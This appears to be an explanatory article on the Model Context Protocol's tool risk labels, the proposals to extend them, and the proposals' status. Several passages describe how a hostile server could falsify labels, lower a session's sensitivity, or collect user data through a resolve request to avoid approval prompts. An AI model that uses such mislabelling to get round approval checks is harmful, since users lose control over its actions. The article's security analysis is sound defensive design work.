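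MCP's hints provide neither. A payment tool can accept a key as an argument, but each client has to discover this from the tool's schema or description. A key also makes `idempotentHint` harder to interpret. The tool's author can truthfully set it to true, because repeating a call with the same arguments, including the key, has no further effect. But if the model fills in the arguments again for a retry and invents a new key, the user pays twice.

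A retry can do harm even without this complication. Suppose the agent sets a note's title to "Draft 2" and loses the connection. Before it retries, the user renames the note "Final". The agent's second call changes the title back to "Draft 2". `set_title` is still idempotent in the schema's sense, but the hint doesn't cover changes that someone else makes between the two calls.

In the other example, an agent has a budget of €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, which puts the trip €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user is left with a ticket for a trip that isn't happening.

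`destructiveHint` doesn't cover this. A booking only adds a reservation, so an author could honestly label the tool non-destructive. Under the rule that requires a prompt unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive, the agent would buy the flight without asking. Under the stricter rule, which skips the prompt only for read-only tools, the agent would ask. However, a user with €1,500 to spend might find two separate prompts for €900 and €700 acceptable, so they would need to see the total.

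`reversibleHint` would be an improvement, but a yes or no leaves out the cancellation fee and the deadline. Whether a ticket is refundable also usually depends on the fare. Trofimov and Novikov suggest tools that return a price without booking, or that hold a reservation until a stated time. The agent could then add up the prices before committing to anything.

The paper describes eight kinds of failure, including sending a job offer before the company has approved it and a supplier acting on an offer that the agent later withdraws. According to the paper, the hints give limited help against duplicated actions and none against the other seven. The examples show what the hints can't express, but they are constructed, and the census counted labels rather than failures, so neither shows how often this limitation causes failures.

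MCP's tasks feature, introduced in November 2025 and separate from the hints, is closer to a status check. It gives the client a reference for checking whether a long-running job has finished. Trofimov and Novikov explain that this solves only part of the problem. Cancelling a task sends the server a request to stop but doesn't undo what it has already done, and if the connection drops before the reference arrives, the client again can't determine whether the job started.

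### Asking the server about a particular call

Some of these gaps exist because a tool's author writes the labels before anyone knows what a call will contain. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), by Sam Morrow of GitHub, proposes letting the client ask for the labels again once it knows what the call contains. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the document MCP requires for a change to the protocol.

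The example is a `manage_files` tool that can read or delete files depending on an argument named `action`. Like the database `query` tool, it needs fixed labels that cover its worst case. Under the proposal:

1. The model chooses `manage_files` and sets `action` to `read`.
2. The client sends the tool's name and these arguments to the server in a `tools/resolve` request.
3. The server returns the tool's definition with labels for this call, here read-only and non-destructive.
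4. The client applies its approval policy to the new labels and then makes the call.

If the server doesn't support the request, the client uses the fixed labels. A client that classifies calls itself can already check whether `action` is `read`, but the server may have information that isn't in the arguments. Morrow's example is whether a GitHub repository is public or private. A server could use the same request to ask for extra permission only when the repository is private, but Morrow leaves that for a later proposal.

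Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the idea but asked what a client should do if the returned definition has a different argument schema, which could make the arguments it just sent invalid. `tools/resolve` also creates a privacy problem, because the client sends the tool's inputs to the server to find out whether it needs to ask the user about sending them. A hostile remote server could collect the user's tax records from this request, even if the client never calls the tool. The request is therefore safe only if the client already trusts the server with the data.

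A tool author can get much of the benefit today by splitting `manage_files` into one tool that reads and another that deletes, as gyorgy recommends. This requires a few more tool definitions, but every fixed label is then accurate. Splitting works less well when the risk depends on something outside the call, such as whether a repository is private or a fare is refundable.

### Labels on responses

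SEP-1913, which Morrow wrote with Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would label the data a tool returns. This suits `search_emails` much better than a fixed label, which has to cover any message in the mailbox. If a search finds two messages from colleagues and one from a stranger, the server could label each separately.

According to gyorgy, a response could have a sensitivity of low, medium or high, a mark for private data, a warning of possible malicious activity, and a record of where the data came from. Results could also have their own `openWorldHint`, and the client could pass labels along with later requests, according to a summary on SamMorrowDrums' pull request.

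The proposal then applies three rules to the session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false mark stays on once any response has set it, and the list of sources only grows. This is how the first two rules would work in an invented session:

| Response | Its own labels | Session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's shopping notes | low, private | low, private |
| A public web page | low, open-world | low, private, open-world |
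| An email from a hospital | high, private, open-world | high, private, open-world |
| The shopping notes again | low, private | high, private, open-world |

The last response is harmless, but the model still has the hospital's email in its context and could repeat part of it in anything it writes. The client can't reliably recognise a paraphrase, so it has to keep treating the session as sensitive. If a session's sensitivity could fall, a hostile server could also lower it by returning something with a low label.

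The drawback is that long sessions end up under the strictest rules. An agent that opens the hospital's email in the morning would need approval to send anything outside for the rest of the day, including a lunch order. The user could start a new session for the lunch order, but the agent would lose the context it had built up.

In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted a trial version in Python that applies the rules and passes the labels between tools. Its examples include a health clinic server with eight labelled tools, and a test in which the software has to stop several agents from leaking data. This shows that a client could follow the rules, but server authors may not label millions of individual responses accurately. Authors who leave out four fixed hints are unlikely to label each response by hand.

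Among the other proposals, SEP-1984 would add a broader set of tool labels for governance and user interfaces, and SEP-2417 concerns model preferences for tools. Three more would each add a single hint: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

### The case for keeping the vocabulary small

Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft of what became SEP-1984 that it was unclear "how a client would behave differently" with the new labels. This is a sensible thing to ask of a field that thousands of authors would have to fill in. The Model Context Protocol post turned it into the first of five tentative tests for new annotations:

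1. What would a client do differently because of the label?
2. Is the label useful if the client doesn't trust the server?
3. Could the author put it in `_meta`, a field that already accepts custom data?
4. Does it help the client understand what tools can do together?
5. Is it a hint, or does its value depend on something enforcing it?

Under the third test, many ideas belong in `_meta` rather than in the standard. A company that runs both the client and the server can put its own labels there and see whether they help before proposing them to everyone. Other companies' clients won't recognise those labels, so `_meta` can't replace a standard hint that every client should act on.

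Of the labels under discussion, `egressHint` does best on these tests. It is meant to address the risks of combining tools, and a client could use it to decide when to prompt in a marked session. It is also partly useful when the server is untrusted, because the client can believe a label saying that a tool sends data out, though not one saying that it doesn't. A client could also act on `reversibleHint`, which could distinguish `set_title` from `delete_note`, two tools that now have identical labels. An idempotency key fails the fifth test because it protects the user only if the server recognises repeats. The key should be part of how the tool works, and a hint could at most indicate that it is there.

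Another argument for fewer labels is that few clients act on the current ones. MCPProxy's developers argue for richer labels, but Dumbris acknowledges that MCPProxy collects `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint` without using either to route calls. Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations* describes a cycle in which server authors don't add labels because clients ignore them, and clients ignore them because few servers have them. New hints would face the same problem, since few servers would have them at first.

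More labels don't help against a hostile server either, because it can falsify the new ones too. If a client marks sessions only when a server declares that it returns untrusted content, a hostile server will omit that declaration. The client can avoid this by marking the session after any result from a server it has no reason to trust. That requires no new label, but it means more prompts. The proposed labels would therefore mostly let clients ask the user less often when a server labels its tools accurately, which is also the most that the existing four can do.

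### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become part of MCP by late November 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final SEPs. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417 as "Draft", meaning each has a sponsor and is under informal review. The three single-hint proposals were at an earlier stage in March and aren't on the charter's agenda.

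The Tool Annotations Interest Group appears to have decided nothing yet. Its charter, dated 20 April 2026, names Morrow and Reichel as facilitators and allows the group to make recommendations but not to change the specification. In June, the README in its repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), contained only a title. In late November, the group's Model Context Protocol page still listed three open questions: whether labels should change between calls, whether responses should have labels, and whether a few hints are better than a larger vocabulary.

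The project's rules make quick progress unlikely. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal normally needs the backing of a working group. An interest group can't provide that backing, but it can start a working group to do so. The protocol's roadmap of 16 November doesn't include risk labels in any of its five priority areas, and proposals outside those areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The roadmap mentions a different set of annotations, which describe the audience and priority of content. Most developers haven't adopted them, and the maintainers are considering dropping them.

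The next version of the Model Context Protocol specification is due on 30 March 2027. According to the announcement of the new schedule, every proposal in a release must be final two and a half months beforehand, so the drafts have until mid-January to make this one. The following release is planned for 28 September 2027.
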